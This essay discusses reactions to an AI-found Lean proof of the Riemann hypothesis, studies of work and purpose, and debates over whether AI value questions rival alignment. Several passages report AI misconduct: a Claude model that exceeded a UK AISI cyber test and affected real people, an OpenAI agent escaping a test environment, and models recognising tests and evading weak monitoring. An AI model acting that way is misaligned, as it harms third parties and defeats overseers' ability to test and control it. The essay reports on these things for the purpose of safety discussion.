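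On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is roughly that prime numbers never stray too far from their expected distribution. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. By the next day, the organisations behind Lean had confirmed the proof, and other mathematicians had run their own checks (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

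No human has read the whole proof. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge said a version in ordinary mathematical prose would take about 60,000 pages, after first joking that it would exceed 250,000. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Mathematicians used to learn that a theorem was true and why more or less together. Now that they can know a theorem is true without knowing why, it is easier to see which of the two they wanted.

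### What mathematicians think is left

Four months earlier, at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, the mathematician Steven Strogatz had told a panel that he expected AI to solve problems better than people, ask questions that people found interesting, and explain the answers better too. He asked whether mathematics would still be fun then (Quanta Magazine, *Live from ICM 2026*, 2026).

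Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, thought debates about superintelligence tended to have little value, partly because nobody defines it. Akshay Venkatesh was willing to suppose that Strogatz was right. He said that when he arrived at graduate school, he met people much better at mathematics than he was and thought he would never be as good as them. He was happy to spend his life on a beautiful subject anyway.

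This is a good answer to Lee Sedol, because it shows that someone can love a field without hoping to be the best in it. It is a weaker answer to a pessimist, because an AI that can run thousands of copies of itself might leave people no problems to solve. Venkatesh's brilliant classmates could not work on everything, so there were always problems left for him, and he solved some important ones.

Most mathematicians who have written about this think understanding is what remains. Venkatesh compared his work to storytelling, in which proofs are "part of the grammar". *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) calls theorems the residue of mathematics and human understanding its product. Each reader has to rebuild that understanding, even though the theorem itself can be copied. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, written shortly after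 the Navier–Stokes result, the mathematician Matt Baker also says the main point of doing mathematics is to improve human understanding.

Terence Tao's version is the most detailed. He divides solving a problem into five stages:

1. Somebody finds a proof.
2. People or computers verify it.
3. Somebody explains it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use it in their own work.
5. It enters the textbooks, often with a better proof than the first one.

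In the past, whoever found a proof usually understood it and could teach it, so mathematicians rewarded finding proofs and took understanding and teaching them for granted. Tao thinks AI will produce more proofs than people can absorb, and he wants the profession to give less credit for being first. He suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, a standard that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not meet, although it is correct.

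He also warns that explanations can be too polished. When a human author finds a step hard, the writing usually shows it, perhaps through an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn where to slow down. AI prose tends to remove these signs, so a proof may become easy to read but hard to learn from.

A pessimist would point out that AI may also learn to do the new job Tao's argument gives mathematicians. Tao expects AI's explanations to improve considerably. But an AI cannot understand a proof on someone's behalf, at least until machines can edit brains. So people can still make it their purpose to understand things, though they may no longer be needed to help others understand them.

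Kempes and Krakauer's argument about science has the same weakness. They imagine an alien arriving on Earth with everything scientists hope to discover already worked out. They think scientists would be busier than ever, because it might take generations to learn what the alien knew and debate what it meant. That is plausible, and many people would find such a life fascinating. But scientists would be learning what the alien already knew, and some would miss making discoveries themselves.

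Others emphasise *taste*, the ability to tell which questions and results are worth caring about. Vakil doubts anyone can mechanise it. Baker disagrees, at least about creativity, and expects AI to match or surpass the most creative mathematicians fairly soon. Strogatz thinks people will have better taste than machines only in the short term.

The dispute is partly about what taste is. If it is the ability to predict which ideas will be fruitful, AI could well become better at it. If taste is what people find beautiful or interesting, AI could predict people's reactions but wouldn't replace them. Another panellist, Alex Kontorovich, similarly argued that even if AI asks its own questions, whoever pays for its electricity wants the answers for some reason. This secures a role for people as customers, though perhaps not for mathematicians in particular.

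Teaching is a more practical answer. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, argues in Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* that education will matter as much as ever, and Baker expects universities to value good teachers more than they used to. Kontorovich compares AI to a forklift to explain to his students why they should still do their homework. It makes sense to use a forklift to load a truck, or to practise loading trucks if you want to learn to drive one, but not to bring it to the gym to lift the weights for you. He says that test scores now fall into two groups, and that students who use AI to understand the material score much higher than those who have it do their homework.

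Strogatz disliked the comparison of mathematics to exercise. He said people play football because it is a beautiful game, not just to strengthen their legs, and that he wants to do mathematics for the same reason. If mathematics were only training for the mind, its value would depend on people having something else to use their minds for.

Jeremy Avigad, who directs an American institute for computer-assisted mathematics, is less confident about teaching. Colleagues keep telling him that there are still professional chess players. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026), he finds this "small comfort", because schools don't make children play chess for thirteen years and few people can earn a living as chess tutors. Universities employ many mathematicians to teach engineers and business students, who may soon need different courses. He worries mainly about jobs. Someone could lose a job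 in mathematics and still be interested in it, but most people could not spend forty hours a week on it unless somebody paid them.

Michael Harris, a number theorist, defends mathematics as play. In Boston Review he quotes two Belgian mathematicians. One told the queen of Belgium that mathematicians do it because they like it, and the other chose the career when he learned that he could earn his living by playing. Harris calls this unalienated labour, meaning work that people do freely and whose results they share. He worries more about companies owning mathematics than about machines becoming better at it. He describes an email offering mathematicians $185 to $400 an hour to help train an AI model. The company would own the results, and he considers this a textbook case of alienated labour.

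If Harris is right, some of the unhappiness among mathematicians has little to do with being surpassed. A machine that belonged to everyone and explained itself openly might leave the play intact. Baker is angry partly for similar reasons. He objects to companies that spend millions of dollars solving famous problems to beat their commercial rivals and give too little credit to the mathematicians whose ideas they used.

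The last answer is that people should keep *control* of their destiny. Barak thinks this will require an educated society that can follow what AI discovers. Avigad similarly values mathematics because it lets people ask precise questions, demand reasons and check the answers independently, so that they can use AI without handing over their decisions. Unlike play, this would make mathematicians useful to everybody else. It is probably the best reason to think the world will still need them, but only if people can follow the reasoning. Barak is optimistic that they can, because abstraction has already compressed centuries of physics into a university course, though seventeen million lines of Lean will be a demanding test. He accepts that people might not follow every step, just as nobody now checks a computer's multiplication.

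### What mathematicians have lost

Some mathematicians have responded with grief. Baker quotes his colleague Josephine Yu, for whom research feels like a conversation with people who lived hundreds or thousands of years ago. She fears that machines will now mostly talk to one another. A theorem from an AI doesn't give her the same awe, and she wouldn't buy AI-generated songs from her favourite band either. She is also sad that AI is "burning the ladders for the next generation".

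Vakil also worries that students will lose the problems they learn from. An adviser used to be able to give a new graduate student a theorem that worked in one setting and ask her to extend it to a slightly different one. She could probably do it, and she would have to understand the original theorem to succeed. AI can now solve many of these problems. Kontorovich replied that she would still learn from solving one, but she might find it hard to spend six months on something AI could give her in an afternoon.

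Avigad describes a case in which this nearly happened. Sidharth Hariharan, a doctoral student, had spent almost two years helping to translate a proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions into Lean. A company called Math Inc. contributed to the project, then went quiet and finished it with its own AI. Hariharan came to Avigad's office "looking pale". Nobody had doubted the original theorem, so a formal proof had little value by itself. The team wanted to understand the argument better and build a library that others could use, and they feared nobody would do this work once the company had declared the project done. The company eventually agreed to share credit and help improve the code.

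This is good evidence for part of the pessimist's case. Everything the team valued was still possible, but an AI's success threatened to take away their reason for continuing. A golfer doesn't feel this way when another player finishes a hole first, because the rules make her round a separate attempt. Mathematicians, however, have been playing one shared game in which each problem has only one first solution.

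Machines can also open up new problems. Kontorovich pointed out that a week after AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, human mathematicians used its techniques to settle an unrelated question, the sum-product problem. Go players similarly learned new moves from the programs that beat them.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has made both reactions stronger. Yates compares it to waking to find that a mountain outside your bedroom window has disappeared, and wondering which landmarks will go next. Landymore reports that a mathematician who says he had been working on his own proof for over a decade felt forced to release it early. That proof is under 1,000 pages, so if it is correct, people may learn far more from it than from Claude's, even though it came second.

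De Toffoli and Duede (2026) give the strongest defence of the human part of mathematics in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof should be something mathematicians can share, understand and gain insight from. This definition would not make the Riemann hypothesis any less certain, but they are right that a correct answer is only part of what mathematicians wanted. Cutts (2026) is more cheerful in *AI is turning math into a science*, arguing that mathematicians used to be both the telescope and the astronomer, and that AI is separating the two roles. Astronomers don't mind that telescopes see better than they do, but AI, unlike a telescope, might take over the astronomer's role too.

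Mathematicians haven't lost interest. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof. Eleven days after a famous problem is solved, it is too soon to judge whether people will still want to work in the field.

The people who write essays and sit on panels are also not typical, even of mathematicians. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics that collects many such reflections, warns that its selection is not an estimate of what the community thinks. Most of these writers have secure jobs and chose a career they would happily pursue for its own sake. Baker says that AI is a fantastic tool for him "at this stage in my career", but that students and researchers without tenure are understandably panicking. People who never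 loved their work may find it harder than mathematicians do to say what their work is for, or they may find it easier because they have less to lose.

### Losing work

A different kind of evidence comes from people who lost their jobs. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published the classic study in 1933. It covers Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930, leaving about three-quarters of the village's 478 families with no one in work. The three and their colleagues visited families, collected diaries of how people spent their days, and timed villagers walking down the main street.

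After losing their factory jobs, people had more free time but did less of almost everything. Loans from the village library fell by about half in two years, although it had stopped charging for them. Men struggled to say what they had done all day, and they walked more slowly than the women and stopped more often. The women had lost their factory jobs too, but they still had households to run on very little money, so other people needed them every day. Many of these women still wanted to go back to the factory, and not only for the wages.

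The difference between men and women supports the view that people need to be needed. But the villagers were also very poor, and poverty could explain much of their apathy. When the researchers grouped families by how well they were coping, those they called "unbroken" had about 34 schillings a month per adult, the resigned had 30, those in despair had 25, and the apathetic had 19. People who earned anything on the side also risked losing their benefit, which discouraged some of the activity that might have helped.

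*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), by Reshmaan Hussam and three co-authors, separates the effect of work from that of income. In an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, the researchers offered some people paid work, gave others a weekly payment of the same value without work, and compared both with a control group. The work improved psychological well-being substantially more than the money alone did. When the researchers offered those with jobs the chance to keep working for a while without pay, 66% were willing.

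This is strong evidence that work gives people something besides money, but weaker evidence that they need to be useful. A job in a refugee camp also gives people a routine and a reason to leave the house, which clubs and games could provide too.

Social standing also affects how people feel about being out of work. *Changing Identity: Retiring from Unemployment* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) used a long-running German household survey and found that unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, even though they were not working before or after. People who retired from jobs showed no such increase. The most likely explanation is that a retired person is doing what society expects, while an unemployed person feels like a failure. If AI took everyone's job at once, nobody would need to feel like a failure for not working, so studies of unemployment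 probably exaggerate how miserable people would be.

Retirement also shows what can happen to purpose when people keep an income and a respectable position. Ayse Yemiscigil, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Ashley Whillans studied 8,113 older Americans in *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life* (2021). People who feel less purpose might retire earlier, which would skew a simple comparison of retirees with workers, so the researchers used the ages at which Americans become eligible for state pensions, when many retire regardless of how they feel. They found that retirement increased sense of purpose, mainly among poorer people who left jobs they disliked.

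That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people need paid work to have a purpose, and it supports Danaher's claim that many jobs are bad for the people who do them. But retirees may still be useful in other ways, such as looking after grandchildren, driving friends to hospital and sitting on committees, and they can look back on decades in which other people relied on them. A 20-year-old who had never been needed, in a world where machines did all of those things better, would be in a different position, and no study has yet been able to include such a person.

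### Working beside AI

Many people will work with AI before it replaces them, if it ever does. Two large experiments from 2025 suggest that this can make work either more or less enjoyable.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed ideas for new products, alone or in pairs and with or without AI. Individuals with AI did about as well as pairs without it. People who used AI also felt more excited and energetic, and less anxious and frustrated. The result about pairs is less encouraging for people who liked being needed by a colleague.

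*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, by Suqing Wu and colleagues, describes four online experiments with 3,562 participants. Some did a task such as writing a work email with help from ChatGPT, while others did it alone. Everyone then did a different task without AI. Help from ChatGPT improved the first piece of work but not the second. People who went from using AI to working alone reported, on average, about 11% less intrinsic motivation (interest in the task for its own sake) and about 20% more boredom. They also felt more in control once they were working alone.

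These findings cast some doubt on the idea that people could simply choose to do things the slow way once machines had made effort unnecessary. Bostrom's utopians would have to pick up the grammar book knowing that a machine could do better, and having used the machine may make the book duller. But the participants were writing emails, which few people would choose to do for fun. Chess grandmasters often switch between the computer and the board, and most still seem to enjoy playing over the board.

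## Whether these questions matter more than technical ones

Hassabis wants people to start preparing now for life after superintelligence, while Amodei would put nearly all the effort into surviving its arrival. It is hard to say who is right, because one problem can "matter more" than another in several ways. Suppose a couple are expecting a baby and their roof leaks. How they bring up the child is more important than the roof, but the roof is more urgent, because it will rain tonight and the child won't need a school for years. If two roofers are already fixing the roof, though, the father will do more good by reading about schools than by helping them.

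So someone could think that nothing is more important than the values that guide the future, and still spend her whole career on alignment because it can't wait. Someone else could think alignment both more important and more urgent, and work on values because hardly anyone else does. (The comparison flatters AI a little, since a leaking roof rarely kills the family.)

### Surviving and flourishing

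MacAskill has made the fullest case for putting more effort into values. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), he treats the expected value of the future as the product of two factors. *Surviving* is the chance that humanity gets through this century without a catastrophe that makes the future almost worthless. Extinction would count, and so would a takeover by an AI with worthless goals, even if some people lived. *Flourishing* is how good the future will be, on average, if humanity survives, as a fraction of the best people could feasibly achieve.

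| | Surviving | Flourishing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 0.08 |
| All risk removed | 100% | 10% | 0.10 |
| A slightly better future | 80% | 12.5% | 0.10 |
| The best feasible future | 80% | 100% | 0.80 |

The starting point is close to MacAskill's own view. On these numbers, raising the value of the future from 10% to 12.5% of the best would do as much good as removing every risk of catastrophe. Raising it to 100% would add 0.72, 36 times as much as removing all the risk.

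The result depends on which factor is further from its maximum. If *S* is survival and *F* is flourishing, removing all the risk adds (1 − *S*) × *F*, and perfecting the future adds *S* × (1 − *F*). Perfecting the future adds more whenever *S* is larger than *F*, so people can think catastrophe quite likely and still agree with MacAskill about the scale of the two problems. But someone who puts the chance of survival at 5% should disagree, because removing the risk would then add 0.095 and perfecting the future only 0.045. Someone who thinks an ordinary good future would be 90% as good as the best should disagree too. MacAskill's 10% relies on the argument that the best futures are a very narrow target.

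Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with the economist Philip Trammell, adds a subtler argument. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In a well-run world, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and the future would reach 19% of its potential. In a badly run world, the risk is 38% and the future would reach only 1%. On average, the risk is 20% and the future reaches 10%, as in the table. But 95% of catastrophes would happen in the badly run world, so anyone who prevents one is probably living there. The future she saves will reach only 1.9% of its potential on average, about a fifth of the 10% she might have expected.

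These numbers are only illustrative, and the link between danger and bad government may be weaker than in this example. If it is this strong, the natural response would be to improve how the world is run, which would help with both factors.

The formula also counts only the long-run future, which spans billions of years, so the deaths of the eight billion people alive now would make almost no difference to the total. MacAskill says that obligations to these people are a separate moral reason, which generally favours reducing the risk of catastrophe. That reason is important to most people, who want AI not to kill them or their children, however the long-run future goes.

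### What one more person could do

A problem's scale alone doesn't determine whether extra work on it would help. MacAskill and Trammell also ask how many people already work on each problem and how much progress another person could make.

MacAskill and Trammell expect survival to attract more and more money, because people don't want to die. The American government values a statistical life at around $10 million, which implies that the average American would pay about $10,000 to avoid a 0.1% risk of death. For the whole country, that comes to over a trillion dollars. There is no comparable demand for ensuring that people in ten thousand years avoid a subtle moral mistake. They guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival.

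They are much less confident about progress. They write that if the case for work on flourishing fails, "it probably fails here". A company can hire alignment researchers without anyone's permission, but legal rights for AIs and rules for dividing up outer space would need laws, and perhaps treaties. People may also resist the right answer because it goes against their interests, for example if AIs deserve wages. And the work may take too long. AI safety took many years to become an established field, and MacAskill and Trammell thought a new field would look more worthwhile if AGI were at least three years away. They published that in August 2025, so nearly half of those three years have passed.

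They take some comfort from history. A decade ago, work on AI takeover seemed hopeless to them as well, and there was almost nowhere to do it. Then a few people did the early research and founded organisations that others could join. Researchers can also start with small versions of later problems. For example, governments will soon have to decide who may mine asteroids, and their decision could set a precedent for allocating galaxies later.

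MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than survival, which roughly cancels the advantage of being more neglected. They also guess that its scale is about 100 times greater, so taken literally, their numbers imply that work on flourishing is about 100 times more valuable. Yet they conclude only that the two are at least "in the same ballpark". Their caution is sensible, because any of these guesses could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but it suggests that they don't put much weight on the multiplication. They add that personal fit will often decide the matter for people choosing a career, which seems right, since moral philosophy and machine-learning engineering require different skills.

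### The case for technical work first

A society that treats animals or digital minds badly may correct itself within a century, but it can't if an AI has killed everyone in it. This is a strong reason to think alignment is more urgent, and MacAskill's formula leaves it out because it doesn't account for the order in which problems arrive. The reason is weaker for moral mistakes that would cause lock-in, because nobody could correct those later either.

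A misaligned AI would also settle the question of values for us. People might agree, after long debate, on the right balance of freedom, happiness and variety, but if they then built a superintelligence that pursued something else, their agreement would make no difference. But an aligned AI might help them answer whatever questions remained, so they would lose little by waiting for it.

All of this matters more because the technical work isn't nearly finished. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's latest assessment of its own models, reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the danger from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several limitations of that assessment, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that dangerous tendencies may appear suddenly as models grow.

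Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's risk rating on behalf of the evaluation group METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing from it.

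This reassurance is uncomfortable because we should not expect it to last. A lion cub is safe to play with mainly because it is small. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

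Models also misbehave in less dramatic ways. The UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended test and affected real people and organisations.

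None of this establishes how likely a catastrophe is, but it does make it hard to argue that the chance of survival is so close to its maximum that more technical work would be wasted. It doesn't show that technical work is more neglected, though. Anthropic, METR and the Institute all pay people to look for these failures, while nobody employs a similar team to evaluate a laboratory's idea of a good future.

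### Whether AI could do the philosophy for us

People who would leave the philosophy to an aligned AI are assuming that it will be good at philosophy. Wei Dai, who first became known for his work in cryptography, has questioned this for years. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he argues that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. He could think of three ways in which that might happen, and other people later suggested two more:

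1. People answer the important questions in advance and program the answers into AI.
2. They come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in.
3. AI learns to do philosophy from people, or from simulations of people.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress before settling space, and spends thousands or millions of years thinking.
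5. AIs do what their users want, and enough users care about philosophy to end up with a mostly good future, provided nothing goes badly wrong in the meantime.

Dai thinks something would probably go wrong on each route because of competition and the difficulty of getting everyone to cooperate. One commenter called this an argument from lack of imagination. Dai answered that if people spend years looking for an easy route and find only hard ones, that is useful evidence that the problem is hard. He also admits a significant chance that a pretty good future needs much less philosophy than he fears.

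The fifth route is the closest to what AI companies are trying to do. Dai objects that AI might corrupt its users' values, whether or not anyone intended it to. A cautious AI would ask its user whenever it was unsure what she wanted, but the questions might change what she wanted. Another commenter suggested that the AI could hold back risky questions until it had helped people work out how values become corrupted. This helps only if AI is already good at that kind of work, and Dai doubts it will be unless people make some progress first.

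He expects AI to be better at research with checkable answers than at philosophy. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a suitable language, but it can't check an argument that pigs have rights. Companies also have far more customers for code than for moral philosophy. If AI made technology advance a hundred times faster and philosophy only ten times faster, people would have to make decisions about digital minds and distant galaxies long before they understood them.

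The same commenter pointed out that people were already much better at technology than at philosophy. The important question is whether AI makes that gap grow faster than it would have anyway. The commenter guessed that AI might even shrink it, because humans are "just barely" capable of philosophy and AI would have more room to improve on them there, though nobody has much evidence either way.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who wrote *Can AI do philosophy?* while visiting Forethought, sees about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The blogger argues that evolution produced creatures who can do some philosophy even though it selected our ancestors for having children, and that engineers could aim for philosophical skill directly. Philosophy also doesn't require slow experiments. The blogger estimates that current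 models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students.

Bentham's Bulldog describes two ways to improve AI's philosophical reasoning. In the first, human philosophers would train an AI to reason slightly better than they do, which relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. That AI would then judge the next one, and so on. In the second, which comes from Carl Shulman, developers would build several superintelligences that reason in different ways, see which does best on questions with checkable answers, and ask that one the questions whose answers can't be checked.

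The ladder might end with a brilliant Kantian and a brilliant utilitarian who still disagree. Shulman's contest might pick the best forecaster of elections, whose methods could be useless for deciding whether a painless death harms anyone. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that either plan could fail in these ways but thinks AIs would probably still come closer to the right answers than humans do. That is plausible for mistakes caused by bias or muddle, but less plausible if the starting intuitions are wrong, because a thinker who reasons very consistently from a bad intuition can end up far from the right answer.

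### A smaller target

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith agrees that AI has to do philosophy well, but he wants much less from it than Dai does. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

Carlsmith means the kind of philosophy people do when they apply a familiar concept to an unfamiliar case. A child learns what honesty is from ordinary conversations, and later has to decide whether a true but misleading statement is dishonest. AIs will meet many cases unlike anything in their training, so they need both the ability and the disposition to extend human concepts as people would on reflection. He expects the ability to come with time, because a superintelligence would know very well how people reason, and he thinks the disposition is the main challenge.

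He calls this philosophy "human-like" rather than "correct" because some of these questions may have no correct answer. For example, whether people may use pigs in medical experiments might depend on how we extend our existing moral concepts, and other ways of extending them might be no less rational. We could still want AI to extend them the way we would.

Carlsmith differs from Dai mainly over how much people have to get right, and by when. Nobody needs sophisticated philosophy to know that an AI should not kill everyone, lie about its motives or copy itself onto computers outside its makers' control. People also survive most philosophical mistakes. They disagree about whether a fetus is a person, so many of them must be wrong, but society still functions. He would therefore first build AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, and then use them to help with questions that need finer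 judgement. In his view, people have to take the next few steps well, but they have never needed to know where those steps will eventually lead.

Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation, which brings him quite close to Dai. An AI doctor might know exactly which true sentence, in which tone of voice, would make a frightened patient agree to an operation. Whether saying it would be good medicine or manipulation is a philosophical question, and the patient may be unable to judge. People can't safely leave this question until AI can help with it, because the AI that helped them could be manipulating them.

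Carlsmith's order of work makes sense for questions that can wait. But it assumes that people will stop to ask obedient AIs about ethics once they have them. A company under pressure from its rivals might ask its AIs to build the next model instead.

### Obvious problems and obscure ones

Dai has a more radical objection to putting technical work first. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he distinguishes problems that company leaders and governments can easily understand from problems they can't. Leaders probably won't release an AI while an obvious problem remains, but they may well release it despite an obscure one. Solving an obvious problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the obscure ones. On this argument, some alignment research could do more harm than good. Dai says he had the idea while trying to work out why he felt bad that Carlsmith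 was joining Anthropic, even though he had long wanted more philosophers to work on alignment.

The argument assumes that leaders stop when they see a problem. One commenter doubted this, because the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, started calling itself "MechaHitler". But OpenAI's pause in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, suggests that leaders sometimes do stop. If companies release their models even when they can see a problem, solving an obvious problem just makes the models safer. If they do stop, Dai has a point, but somebody still has to solve the obvious problems eventually, since one of them could kill everyone.

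His practical advice is better than his argument against technical work. He thinks explaining an obscure problem until decision-makers understand it is almost as good as solving it. Such explanations would be useful whether or not alignment research speeds up releases.

A further argument, from late 2025, is that research will not solve the problems that remain after alignment. These include the welfare of AIs and animals, the misuse of AI by cruel people, gradual disempowerment, and serious moral error. Some resemble philosophical problems on which people have made very little progress in 300 years, and because of AI, people may have less than ten years left to solve them. Failure on any one of these problems could ruin the future. If there were eight, and researchers had a 50% chance of solving each in time, the chance of solving them all would be about 0.4%. Even with a 90% chance for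 each, it would be only 43%.

The arithmetic assumes that the problems are independent, which they probably are not, since a wiser society would do better on all of them. But the arithmetic is still a good reason to prefer work that helps with many problems at once. The main proposal is to pause AI development, now or once AI is about as capable as people and can help with the thinking. The argument's supporters have doubts about this too. A pause is hard to arrange, and people who don't care about animals or digital minds might waste it. It would also need research to specify what people had to learn before the pause could end.

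### Whether the two kinds of question separate

MacAskill's formula treats surviving and flourishing as separate factors, but some work affects both. An engineer who aligns an AI must align it *with* something. MacAskill and Trammell would like a target that would still produce a good future if people lost control of the AI, and would help them towards viatopia rather than lock-in if they kept control.

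The engineer can't avoid the choice by making the AI do whatever its users want, because that would give control of the future to whoever happened to be using it. Appealing to "human values" doesn't avoid it either. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that evolutionary debunking arguments create difficulties even for stating the alignment problem. According to these arguments, if we hold a value only because it helped our ancestors survive and breed, we have less reason to think it is correct. A preference for one's own group might be such a value. The engineer would then have to decide whether AI should share that preference or help people overcome it, and she couldn't settle that by experimenting on the model.

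Other technical work depends little on values. A secure test environment or a method for detecting whether a model is lying about its plans would be equally useful to a Catholic and a utilitarian. Research on manipulation depends partly on values, because engineers can't test for manipulation until somebody has defined it.

Sorting questions by whether a later society with better AI could still answer them is therefore more helpful than sorting them by whether they are technical. People don't need to decide yet how to divide up the galaxies, provided that nobody seizes them first, or what would give their great-grandchildren a purpose. But some value questions are as urgent as most technical ones, because companies and governments are already deciding what counts as manipulation and whose instructions an AI should follow, and they may soon decide which arrangements will be hard to undo.

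### Philosophers at AI companies

Until recently very few people worked on such questions. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai asked why almost nobody else was trying to make AI good at philosophy, and described four people he had talked to. One expected to leave philosophy to uploaded humans. Another had an idea that would probably work but was too busy to publish it. The third kept the subject in mind while working on other things. The fourth thought it important and neglected but was better suited to alignment. A commenter who expected everyone to die soon unless regulation and safety progressed rapidly called the subject "important, but not (as) urgent".

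The companies have since become more interested. In *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, Mohammad, Detrow and Yu (2026) say that a growing number of laboratories are recruiting philosophers. Evaluators have also started to look at related skills. METR (2026) included a test of conceptual argument alongside tasks in AI research when it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

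The hiring shows that laboratories think philosophers can help them develop models. That is some evidence against treating alignment as pure engineering, and it makes the field a little less neglected than it was when Dai complained. But companies have commercial reasons to want a chatbot that can discuss abortion or a dying parent sensibly, so the new jobs may have little to do with the distant future. The hiring also doesn't show how much influence the philosophers have. A philosopher who concluded that her company should delay its next model could not bring about a delay unless someone with the power to order it had a reason to listen to her.
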